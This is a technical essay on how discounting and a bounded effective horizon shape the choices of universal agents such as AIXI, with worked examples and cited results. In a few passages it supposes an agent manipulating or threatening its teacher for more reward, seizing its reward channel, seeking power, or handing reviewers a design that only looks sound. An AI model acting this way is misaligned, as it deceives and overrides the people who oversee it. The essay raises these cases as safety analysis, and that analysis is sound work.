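# What a universal agent loses when its effective horizon is bounded

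## Universal agents, discounting and the effective horizon

A universal agent is an idealized decision-maker that plans over a large class of possible environments, typically every environment that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI learns from experience and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation in its definition. Theorists use it as a precise upper limit on what an agent could do with unlimited computation.

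A universal agent's effective horizon is the number of future steps over which reward noticeably affects its choices. This is separate from how well the agent reasons. Two agents with identical beliefs about the world can behave very differently if one counts reward over the next ten steps and the other over the next ten million. Some AI safety researchers have proposed bounding the horizon so that the agent has less to gain from lasting power. The bound also has drawbacks, and working them out requires exact definitions.

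### The agent, its environment and its history

At each time step t, the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment responds with a percept consisting of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot as an example. Its actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

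The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule that maps each history, together with the agent's latest action, to probabilities over the next percept. Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through reward, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. Universal agents do not assume this. The next percept may depend on an action from a million steps ago, and a single mistake may permanently rule out good outcomes.

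Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it starts with a whole class of candidates. It gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν) and predicts with the weighted average of them all:

ξ = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν

This average is the Bayes mixture. After each percept, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying w(ν) by the probability that ν gave to the percept and dividing by the probability that the mixture gave to it (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). If a candidate gave the percept a probability of 90 percent and the mixture gave it only 30 percent, the candidate's weight triples. If the candidate gave it a probability of zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

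AIXI is the agent that results when the class contains every computable environment and the weights favour simplicity. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. AIXI is the policy that maximizes expected reward under that mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version of the definition on one line. With W as shorthand for its last term, it reads:

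a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_t + … + r_m] · W

The formula is easiest to read from the right. W is a sum of weights 2^(−ℓ(q)), one for each computer program q that fits, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each of these programs is a candidate for the true environment. A universal computer, which can run any program, runs q with the agent's actions from the first step to step m as input. The program fits if it outputs exactly the percepts in question, including those the agent has already received. A program that gets any past percept wrong drops out of the sum, and this is the only way the agent learns.

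The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m, the agent's last. The alternating max and Σ before them describe a planning procedure called expectimax. For each possible action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will then take the best next action, averages again, and continues until step m. The "arg max" on the far left returns the first action of the best such plan.

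AIXI is the best agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but no other agent earns more in expectation under the simplicity weights. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses a pair of environments to show why no agent can be best in every environment. In one, a first action of 1 leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and a first action of 0 leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped, so no agent can do well in both. The average also depends on the choice of weights, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

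None of this determines the horizon m. In 2003 Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model, and it is still a significant one. Genewein and colleagues note that for a task without a set end, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, so the designer has to choose a weighting.

### Discount functions and the effective horizon

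An agent with no last step faces an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are hard to compare. Reward 1 at every step and reward 1 at every second step both add up to infinity. The usual repair is a discount function: a list of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on, with a finite total. The agent multiplies the reward of step t by γ_t. The weight that remains from step t onward is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

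and the discounted value of a policy at step t is its expected weighted reward divided by that remaining weight:

V_t = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …]

The expectation E is taken over the futures that the policy and the environment produce together, given the history so far. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age, so values early and late in the agent's life are on the same scale. The division doesn't change the agent's decisions, because it scales the value of every option by the same factor.

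The ε-effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a share ε of the remaining weight. In Leike's notation:

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_{t+k} / Γ_t ≤ ε

Leike proves that two policies that act alike up to the ε-effective horizon differ in value by at most ε, in any environment and whatever they do afterwards. Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little, so they can change which option is best when the options are otherwise nearly equal.

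The most common discount function is geometric, with γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1. Its remaining weight is Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so the ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is γ^k, which does not depend on the age t. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is the smallest k with 0.99^k ≤ 0.01. Since ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, the horizon is 459 steps at every age. The current step has a share 1 − γ = 0.01 of the remaining weight. Full reward on every step after those 459 is therefore worth slightly less to this agent than full reward on the current step alone.

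With γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the agent's horizon grows with its age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use this function as an example in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They think a theory of agents should allow growing horizons, partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they get older. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms in the sum cancel, leaving Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio is t/(t + k), which reaches 0.01 when k = 99t. From its fifth step onward, this agent looks further ahead than the geometric one, and the gap keeps growing.

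The table gives the horizon for ε = 0.01 under four weightings.

| Weight of step t | Remaining weight Γ_t | Horizon at age 100 | Horizon at age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 100 · 0.99^t | 459 | 459 |
| 1 up to step 20,000, then 0 | 20,001 − t | 19,702 | 9,901 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about 1/ln t | roughly 10^200 | roughly 10^400 |

These figures depend heavily on ε. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets the cutoff at half the remaining weight, which reduces 459 to 69 and 99t to t. Hutter considers a horizon equal to one's age roughly human, since people of age k usually plan for no more than perhaps the next k years.

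A horizon is bounded if, for any given ε, it never exceeds some constant. A bounded horizon can be long. With γ = 0.999999, it is constant at about 4.6 million steps. Its duration also depends on the length of a step, so 459 steps last less than eight minutes if the agent acts once a second and about fifteen months if it acts once a day.

### Four ways to bound the horizon

Bounding an agent's horizon is meant to weaken its incentive to seek power, resources and control of the channel that delivers reward. These usually take effort now and increase reward over a long time afterwards, so an agent that counts the distant future has more reason to seek them. Hutter, imagining a robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society, lists "manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward" among the behaviours to examine, and rates self-improvement as likely because it helps to increase reward. An agent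 that ignores distant reward has less reason to manipulate its teacher or improve itself.

Geometric discounting, one fixed lifetime, a moving window and episodes are the four common ways to impose the bound, and they differ in whether the agent sticks to its own plans. Many people, for example, say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet thirty days later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, though only the delay has changed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an exact test for whether a way of weighting rewards can produce such reversals. The test compares the weights the agent gives to all steps from k onward at the start of its life with the weights it gives them at step k. If the two sets of weights are proportional for every k, the agent never has reason to revise a plan merely because time has passed. Otherwise, there is some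 environment in which it does.

Geometric discounting is time-consistent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coming rewards have weights in the proportion 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on at step 100, just as they did at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit Robert Strotz, an economist, with the result that no other weighting that depends only on the delay until a reward arrives is time-consistent. The growing-horizon function 1/(k(k+1)) is also time-consistent, because it weights each reward by the step k at which it arrives, so step 5,000 has the same weight whatever the agent's age. An agent can therefore plan consistently without a bounded horizon.

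A fixed lifetime passes for the same reason. The agent counts every reward up to step m equally and nothing after it, and m never moves. Its effective horizon is about 99 percent of its remaining life, so the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. In practice, somebody has to know m in advance, and Hutter points out that how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. The bound can also be too large to have any practical effect. Hutter suggested setting m to 2^(2^16), a number with almost 20,000 digits.

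The moving window fails the test. Under this rule the agent always counts the next m steps equally and ignores the rest, so the end point moves forward one step whenever the agent does. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent may at every step either stop and collect a single reward or wait. Stopping pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. With a window of two steps, the agent at step 1 compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing, though at every step it has a sensible plan to collect a reward at the next one.

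A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 does fine in the same environment. At step 9 the offer is 9/10, and waiting one more step is worth 0.99 × 10/11, which is also 9/10, so the agent stops at step 9 or step 10. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps waits until its last step and collects 1000/1001. The moving window is nonetheless common in practice. For example, a chess program that searches a set number of moves ahead uses one. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble there, presumably because few games have rewards structured like those in their example.

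Episodes divide the agent's life into blocks with fixed ends, for instance steps 1 to 1,000 and then 1,001 to 2,000. Inside a block the agent counts only that block's rewards. BoMAI, a proposed universal agent that works inside a sealed room, uses this scheme. Within one block the agent in effect has a fixed lifetime, and it keeps to its plans. Across the boundary the scheme fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, because the steps of the second block had zero weight during the first and now have positive weight, so the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones. This failure is much milder than the moving window's. During the first block the agent is indifferent to everything it might do in the second, so it has no preference there for a later plan to contradict. The conflict arises because the agent may use up in one block something that would have earned it reward in the next.

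### Memory, knowledge and computing power

Bounding the horizon limits which rewards count. In the definition of AIXI, the discount weights appear only in the square bracket, where r_t + … + r_m becomes γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} and so on. The Bayes mixture contains no γ, so given the same history, agents with horizons of one step and a million steps assign the same probabilities to everything, including events far beyond either horizon. The bound doesn't shorten the history either. Hutter stresses that AIXI stores its entire record of interaction, so an agent that looks only five steps ahead can still use its whole history.

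Even a one-step agent, which considers only immediate reward when choosing an action, can learn a great deal. Hutter gives such a version of AIXI the task of predicting a sequence of bits generated by a program, with reward 1 for each correct guess. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the agent makes at most a constant times 2^K wrong guesses in total, because each error eliminates at least one program of about K bits or fewer. Hutter suspected that the true number was far smaller, proportional to K, but could not prove it. The result depends on the fact that a guess does not affect the bits that follow, so the agent has nothing to plan for. Hutter says that a one-step horizon is not enough for more complicated problems.

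A designer can limit an agent's computing power without changing its horizon, and vice versa. Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, AIXItl, limits the length l of the programs it considers and the time t that each may run per step, so the computation time for one step is on the order of t · 2^l. A shorter horizon leaves fewer possible futures to search, but the reduction rarely helps in practice. With only two actions and two percepts available at each step, 459 steps still give 4^459 futures, roughly 10^276. Even a one-step agent is impossible to build if it uses the full universal mixture, because no program can compute the mixture exactly.

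But the bound can affect what the agent later learns. AIXI has no separate drive to explore. According to Genewein and colleagues, it tries unfamiliar actions when the information is likely to raise its long-run reward, and stops when it is certain enough. A shorter horizon leaves fewer later steps in which the information can make up for the reward given up to get it, so an agent with the same prior and the same perfect memory may take fewer of those actions and end up with a less informative history.

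## Projects with long setup that a short-horizon agent declines

A bounded horizon can make an agent turn down a project even when it knows exactly how the project will end. Suppose the agent can either collect a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, or work for d steps without reward and then collect 1 at every step forever. The work might be building a machine that doubles the agent's output. If d is 100, building earns 900 over the first 1,000 steps, while the steady option earns 500. An agent with a short horizon may still choose the steady option.

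### The longest setup an agent accepts

The discounted value of the steady option is 1/2, since any weighted average of equal rewards is that same reward. Building earns nothing during the setup and 1 at every step afterwards, so its value is the share of the discount weight that falls after the setup. For geometric discounting, this share is

Γ_{t+d} / Γ_t = γ^d

and the agent builds only if γ^d exceeds 1/2. With γ = 0.99, building is worth about 0.505 for a setup of 68 steps and 0.4998 for one of 69, so 68 steps is the longest setup the agent accepts. With γ = 0.999 the limit is 692 steps, and with γ = 0.999999 it is 693,146.

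The condition does not depend on the agent's age, so an agent that declines a 69-step project at step 1 also declines it at step one million. In the long run it averages a reward of 1/2 per step when it could have averaged 1. Each step of work shortens the remaining setup, so the agent never abandons a project that it had reason to begin, and it would complete a 100-step project if somebody else did the first 32 steps. An agent with the growing-horizon weights 1/(k(k+1)) instead takes the steady reward at first and begins the 69-step project at step 167.

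If the alternative gives a reward of c per step instead of 1/2, the geometric agent builds only if γ^d exceeds c. The ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t, which Leike compares with ε to find the ε-effective horizon, is also the value of a project with k steps of setup. When the alternative gives only ε per step, the longest setup the agent accepts is therefore one step shorter than the horizon, so an agent with a horizon of 459 steps accepts at most 458 steps of setup. The same holds for any discount function if the agent has to choose now or never.

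An agent with a moving window of m steps earns m − d within the window by building and m/2 by taking the steady option, so it builds if d is below m/2. If the alternative gives a reward of c per step, the agent builds if d is below (1 − c)m. The table compares the longest setups that three agents accept. The first and third agents both have a horizon of 459 steps, if the first agent's horizon is measured at ε = 0.01.

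| Alternative pays per step | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Geometric, γ = 0.999 | Window of 459 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 105 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 692 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 229 | 2,301 | 413 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 4,602 | 454 |

The geometric agent has a horizon of 459 steps, but it will accept a setup nearly that long only when its ordinary work earns almost no reward. If that work already yields a reward of 0.9, the agent won't spend 11 steps on an improvement that would raise its reward to 1 forever.

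Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated a small version of this choice in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent approximates AIμ, a variant of AIXI that knows its true environment, and plans by sampling possible futures. At every step it can either take a reward of 4 or work on a project that gives 1,000 after six steps in a row and nothing before then. Over 200 steps, agents with γ of 0.4 or less always took the small reward and collected 792, while agents with γ of 0.6 or more always pursued the project and collected 33,000. At γ = 0.5 the agent did not choose consistently, probably because the sampling was too imprecise to show which option was better. An exact planner would switch to the project at a γ of about 0.36, so the approximation made the agent somewhat more short-sighted than its discount function implies.

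Lamont and colleagues also tried the weights t^(−1.01), which give a growing horizon. That agent took the small reward for roughly the first 100 steps, then alternated, and finally stuck to the project, earning a total reward of 15,412. Lamont and colleagues attribute the switch to the growing horizon, but the published weights don't explain it, because even at step 1 they make the project worth about 164 and six small rewards worth about 10. The approximate planner probably caused most of the delay, so this run is weak evidence about growing horizons.

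### Tasks the bound excludes and tasks it leaves

Suppose one step is a day, γ = 0.99, and ordinary work gives a reward of 1/2 per day. To double its reward, the agent will spend 60 days building a tool or nine weeks taking a course, but it will decline if the tool takes 80 days or the course takes ten weeks. It will not run a two-year drug trial that gives no reward until the results arrive, however valuable those results are, because no reward can exceed 1.

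Investment follows a slightly different rule because the payoff grows while the agent waits. Each extra day of investment multiplies the eventual reward by 1 + g, where g is the daily return, and the reward's weight by 0.99. The agent therefore waits only while the money grows by more than about 1.01 percent a day, or about 39-fold in a year. Ordinary returns are far lower, so the agent spends everything at once.

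A short-horizon agent can also skip worthwhile maintenance. Suppose a machine yields 1 per day without upkeep until it breaks for good after d days, but 1/2 per day forever with proper upkeep. Neglect is worth 1 − γ^d and upkeep is worth 1/2, so the agent neglects the machine whenever it would last at least 69 days without upkeep.

The bound causes both these losses and the intended safety benefit by making the agent decline projects with a long setup, whether they are useful or harmful. The agent declines to spend 200 days gaining money or influence for the sake of more reward afterwards, just as it declines to build a slow tool. The bound gives no protection against harmful projects with a short setup. If the agent could seize control of its reward channel within three days, it would still have a reason to do so.

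An agent with a bounded horizon can still do a great deal of useful work. It can answer questions, prove theorems, repair software or diagnose a patient, provided that it finishes and receives its reward within its horizon. It can use tools that people spent years building. It can also take part in very long projects that give a fair reward at every step.

Whether the agent takes on a project depends on the delay before the reward, so it can still write a plan that others will carry out over many years. Suppose engineers want a design for a dam that will take ten years to build and should last for a hundred. The agent can write the design in 30 days, and reviewers can reward it on delivery. It has the same beliefs about the dam's fiftieth year as a far-sighted agent with the same history, and it will use them if they improve its expected reward from the reviewers. But that reward doesn't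 depend on how the dam actually performs, so the agent has no reason of its own to prefer a sound design over one that merely looks sound to the reviewers.

### Why a moving window can postpone forever

The moving window also has a weakness unrelated to setup. In the example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent with a two-step window kept waiting for a slightly better payoff and never collected anything. A longer window doesn't help. Suppose the agent can collect a single payoff of 1 − 1/t at any step t. With a window of m steps, the best payoff in view is always the last one, so the agent plans to wait m − 1 steps. At the next step, the window has moved forward and the agent again plans to wait m − 1 steps. It therefore never collects the payoff, even if m is a million. A one-step agent avoids this because it never compares the present with the future, and it collects 1/2 at step 2.

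A geometric agent collects as soon as the payoff at hand is worth at least as much as the next one after discounting:

1 − 1/t ≥ γ · (1 − 1/(t+1))

This simplifies to t ≥ 1/√(1 − γ). Even with γ = 0.999999, the agent collects at step 1,000 and receives 0.999.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent mispredicts its own later actions. Lattimore and Hutter analyze the case where the agent predicts them correctly. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy from which no player wants to deviate. In their version of the example, with payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, exactly two policies qualify. The agent collects at any odd step under one and at any even step under the other. An agent that follows the even-step policy can safely wait at step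 1 because it knows it will collect 2/3 at step 2.

Foresight therefore solves the problem here, but the agent must still choose between policies with different payoffs. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start. They also prove that a nearly consistent agent loses little, so a designer can cut off geometric weights at a distant enough step without much harm.

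Lamont and colleagues report a run in which an agent kept postponing a six-step project. The agent gave a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1 + 1.8k), and at each of the 200 steps it planned to take the small reward once more and then begin the project. By the published formula, though, starting at once was worth about 100 and starting one step later about 89. An exact planner would have started at once, so the run illustrates postponement but doesn't establish that the discount function caused it.

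### The costs of a longer horizon

Hutter points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter calls geometric discounting "no real solution" to the problem of infinite reward sums because it introduces an effective horizon. This might suggest that a universal agent should have no horizon at all.

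But an agent with an unlimited horizon can also postpone forever. In the example with a payoff of 1 − 1/t, the geometric agent collects later and later as γ approaches 1. An agent that doesn't discount collects at the last step of its life, or never if there is no last step.

Hutter gives a more striking case under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After √l consecutive days of work, the agent can take l days of holiday, and it earns reward only on holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 and then take 100 off. One that lives for 10,100 days does best to work for 100 and then take 10,000 off. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would earn only about two thirds of a reward per day. Longer blocks of work are always more efficient, so the longer the agent expects to live, the longer it puts off its holiday. An agent that expects to live forever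 never stops working, despite the heading, and earns nothing.

A bounded horizon prevents this. The best repeating schedule for a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 is to work for 11 days and then take 121 days off, which gives it reward on about 92 percent of days. An agent with a long but finite life does even better in this environment, so the problem comes from the horizon being unlimited, not merely long. Hutter says the agent in the finite case behaves exactly as one wants.

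Long horizons also put more weight on predictions that may be poor. In 2001, Hutter noted that a proof of the universal mixture's accuracy existed only for agents whose age is much greater than their horizon. The proof does not cover an agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead at step 100. Hutter thought that errors about distant rewards might act like random noise and have little influence on the present choice, but he could show this only for a restricted class of environments. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) states that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth even for an unbounded horizon. However, convergence can be slow, and a reasonable speed for slowly growing horizons was still a conjecture.

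Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be a minor detail or a central topic for any system that plans. Hutter favoured giving step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. Hutter preferred this option because a designer can make such an agent more short-sighted by scaling down its later rewards.

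Cancelling geometric discounting by changing the rewards is much harder than imposing it. To cancel it up to step N, a designer could multiply the reward at each step t by γ^(N−t), which makes all N steps count equally. The designer would have to know N in advance, and with γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000 the first rewards would shrink to about 0.00004 of their original size. The agent would also regain every long-horizon incentive up to step N that the bound was meant to remove.

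### Rewards for intermediate progress

A more selective remedy is to reward the agent for progress on particular projects. Similarly, Hutter mentions that chess programs add a heuristic reward at the end of their search window, which estimates how good the resulting position is. The program can then give up a pawn for an attack that will succeed well beyond that window. This works because the programmers or a separate learning process supplied an estimate of how positions tend to turn out.

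In the setup example, suppose the designer pays p for every step of work. The geometric agent then builds if

p · (1 − γ^d) + γ^d > 1/2

With γ = 0.99, p has to exceed about 0.21 for a setup of 100 steps, 0.42 for 200 steps, and almost exactly 1/2 for 1,000 steps. For a very long project, the designer must therefore give the agent about as much reward during setup as it would get elsewhere. With enough reward during setup, the agent accepts a setup of any length.

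Occasional milestone rewards may not be enough to make the agent build, because each reward is capped at 1. When γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on a single step adds at most 0.01 to the discounted value. In the 100-step project, the agent builds if it receives a reward of 1 every fourth step, but not if it receives one only every fifth step.

Some forms of progress reward don't change the agent's choice. A designer might give each stage of the project a score and, at every step, add a reward equal to γ times the new score, minus the old score. When the agent sums these rewards with its discount weights, every score except the starting one cancels, so the total is the same whatever the agent does. Such rewards may help a learning algorithm find a good policy sooner, but an agent that declined the 69-step project without them still declines it. To change the decision, the designer has to add reward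 that favours the project even after discounting.

Rewarding work on a tool before it is finished takes knowledge that the designer may not have. The designer needs some confidence that the tool will eventually be useful, and has to distinguish real progress from activity that looks like it, since an agent that earns 1/2 per step for apparent progress loses almost nothing if the project is a dead end. These judgments are easy for a standard building project with known stages but hard for research, where even experts often cannot tell after a year whether an approach will work.

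The designer also largely determines which long project the agent chooses. Suppose two projects each need 500 steps of setup, after which one yields a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.6. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is equivalent at the start to only about 0.0026 per step. If the designer gives 0.003 more reward per step for work on the worse project, the agent chooses it, even if it knows how both will end. Human ratings of each step are one way to supply these rewards, but they would have to be accurate enough to avoid favoring the worse project.

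## Long-run average reward and the need for a growing horizon

Average reward is the total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps goes to infinity. It counts every step equally, so it measures how well an agent does over a life much longer than its horizon. By this measure, no fixed discount factor γ is good enough for every computable environment, because for each γ there is a simple environment in which the agent earns 1/2 per step forever although 1 per step was available.

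### An environment that defeats any fixed discount rate

In the environment from the setup example, a geometric agent gives up a steady reward of 1/2 for a project with d steps of setup only if γ^d exceeds 1/2. Since γ is below 1, γ^d falls below 1/2 when d is large enough. The agent declines such a project at every age, so its average reward stays at 1/2.

An agent can lose almost all of the long-run average reward available to it. If ordinary work yields only 0.01 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 still declines a 459-step setup, so it averages 0.01 when it could have averaged 1.

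Other bounded horizons fail in the same way. For some fixed number d, the next d steps carry at least 60 percent of the remaining weight at every age. A project with a setup of d steps is then never worth more than 0.4, so the agent always prefers the steady reward of 1/2. An agent with a moving window or episodes declines any setup longer than the window or episode.

Learning doesn't help, because the agent in this example already knows its environment perfectly. Very long setups can also be probable enough to matter, because AIXI's weights favour environments with short programs. A program for this environment needs little more than the number d, which can be enormous and still easy to describe, so a setup of 10^100 steps gets more weight than most setups of a few million steps.

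### Why a known finite environment is easier

The argument depends on the designer having to choose γ before knowing the environment, because a designer who knows the environment can often choose a γ that works. One example is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), an environment with finitely many states and actions in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy also maximizes average reward.

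*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduces the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold on γ above which every policy that maximizes discounted reward is Blackwell optimal, and proves that every finite MDP has such a threshold below 1. This is because a finite MDP has only finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state. The discounted value of each rule is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. Above the last of these points, the ranking of the rules no longer changes.

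The setup example is a finite MDP with d + 1 states, one for each stage of the work and one for the finished machine. Its threshold is 2^(−1/d), which is about 0.9931 for a setup of 100 steps, 0.99931 for 1,000 steps and 0.9999993 for a million.

A single γ can also work for several environments. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem as its own finite-horizon MDP and takes the largest threshold in the collection. This maximum is below 1 if the collection is finite. However, AIXI's class contains the setup example for every d, so the thresholds come arbitrarily close to 1 and no γ below 1 exceeds them all.

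If real projects have a maximum length, a fixed γ can be high enough for all of them. Suppose that one step is a day, ordinary work gives a reward of 1/2, and no worthwhile setup takes more than 50 years. Then any γ above about 0.99996 is enough. But at ε = 0.01, this gives the agent an effective horizon of more than 300 years, and a bound that long would hardly weaken its reasons to seek lasting power.

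Setting γ extremely close to 1 also causes numerical trouble. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), rounding errors can then make the computation rank policies only by their average reward and a first correction for early rewards, missing finer differences. The paper therefore recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1. The numerical problem is minor here, since policies that tie on average reward are equally good in the long run.

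### A horizon that grows with age

Suppose an agent with the weights 1/(k(k+1)) has to choose at age t between building now and never building. Since its remaining weight is Γ_t = 1/t, the project is worth

Γ_{t+d} / Γ_t = t / (t + d)

This exceeds 1/2 from age d + 1 onward, so the agent accepts a 100-step setup from step 101.

If the offer stays open, the agent waits longer than that. By postponing the project one step, it gains 1/2 at step t but loses 1 at step t + d, because the machine is finished one step later. It therefore waits until γ_{t+d} is at least half of γ_t, which happens at an age of about 2.4 d, or step 241 for d = 100. In that case the agent earns 120 in its first 240 steps, nothing during the next 100, and 1 at every step from step 341 onward. Its average reward over m steps is 1 − 220/m, which is 0.78 after 1,000 steps and 0.978 after 10,000, and tends to 1 as m grows.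 The average tends to 1 for every d, though the agent starts the project later when the setup is longer.

A growing horizon helps only if the opportunity is still available once the horizon is long enough for the agent to choose it. Suppose the 100-step project is available only until step 150. At that step it is worth 150/250, or 0.6, and the agent takes its last chance to start. If the project is available only until step 50, it is worth at most 1/3, so the agent turns it down and earns 1/2 forever.

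Every discount function has this weakness. Because its weights have a finite sum, an offer available only at the first step can require a setup so long that less than half of the total weight remains after it. So no discount function gives the best average reward in every computable environment, even if the agent knows which environment it is in. The advantage of a growing horizon over a bounded one is that the agent secures opportunities that last or come back.

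A growing horizon also brings back the incentives the bound was meant to remove. An agent with γ = 0.99 never spends 200 days gaining influence to raise its reward from 1/2 to 1 per day, but an agent that weights day k by 1/(k(k+1)) starts doing so on day 483.

An agent that lengthens its horizon by raising γ from time to time becomes inconsistent, as Hutter points out. For example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the relative weights of the same future steps, so the agent may abandon plans it made under the old weights.

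### When discounted value and average reward agree

Hutter's 2006 comparison of discounting and average reward starts from an arbitrary sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. U_m is the average of the first m rewards, and V_k is the discounted value of the rewards from step k onward.

Hutter proves three results for weights that never increase from one step to the next:

- If k γ_k/Γ_k stays below some constant and U_m converges, then V_k converges to the same limit.
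- If Γ_k/(k γ_k) stays below some constant and V_k converges, then U_m converges to the same limit.
- If U_m and V_k both converge, their limits are equal, whatever the weights.

Another measure of the horizon is the ratio Γ_k/γ_k, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every future step weighed as much as the current one. For geometric weights with γ = 0.99 it is always 100, and for the weights 1/(k(k+1)) it is k + 1. The condition for getting from average reward to discounted value is roughly that the horizon grows at least in proportion to age. The condition for getting from discounted value to average reward is that it grows at most in proportion to age. Hutter shows that neither condition can be weakened. The weights 1/(k(k+1)) satisfy both, so one limit exists exactly when the other does. Geometric weights satisfy only the second condition.

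With geometric weights, the value can fail to converge even when the average reward does. Suppose the rewards come in lengthening runs: one step with reward 1, two with 0, three with 1, four with 0, and so on. The average tends to 1/2, but the geometric value keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1, because at the start of a long run the agent's horizon contains only that run. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon covers more and more runs, and the value converges to 1/2.

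If each run is instead twice as long as the one before, the average keeps oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3. With the weights 1/(k ln² k), whose horizon grows faster, the discounted value still converges to 1/2. So if the horizon grows too quickly, the discounted value can converge even when the average does not.

These results compare two measures of one reward sequence and do not imply that maximizing discounted value also maximizes average reward. In the setup example, declining yields 1/2 by both measures, and building eventually yields 1 by both. The geometric agent still declines because it compares the options before the work begins, when building is worth only γ^d.

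Hutter recommends weights such as 1/k² because they don't require the designer to fix a time scale in advance.

### Learning to do as well as an informed agent

An agent that has to learn its environment may also never find out that something better exists. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) studies when such an agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best achievable in every one of them. The main theorem is that if a finite or countable class contains the true environment and has a self-optimizing policy, then the policy that maximizes expected reward under the Bayes mixture is also self-optimizing.

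The proof uses a policy's shortfall, which is the gap between its value and the best possible value. The mixture agent maximizes weighted average value by definition, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of any other policy. If some policy's shortfall tends to zero in every environment, the mixture agent's weighted average shortfall also tends to zero. Its shortfall in the true environment μ is at most that average divided by the weight w(μ). For example, if the weight is 1/1,000 and the average shortfall is 0.00001, the agent's value is within 0.01 of the optimum.

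A drawback of this version of the theorem, which Hutter acknowledges, is that it concerns agents that know their lifetime m in advance and have a different policy for each m. It describes what happens as m increases. A second version covers a single agent that discounts future rewards, and describes what happens as the agent ages. If there are policies whose discounted value from step k approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every environment of the class as k increases, then the mixture agent's value does so too. This condition has to hold after the actions the mixture agent has actually taken, which are hard to predict, so one usually has to prove it for all possible past actions.

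Hutter then applies both versions to ergodic MDPs, which in this paper are MDPs where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. For the discounting agent, the proof requires that

γ_{k+1} / γ_k → 1

The weights 1/k² meet this condition. Geometric weights don't, since their ratio is always γ.

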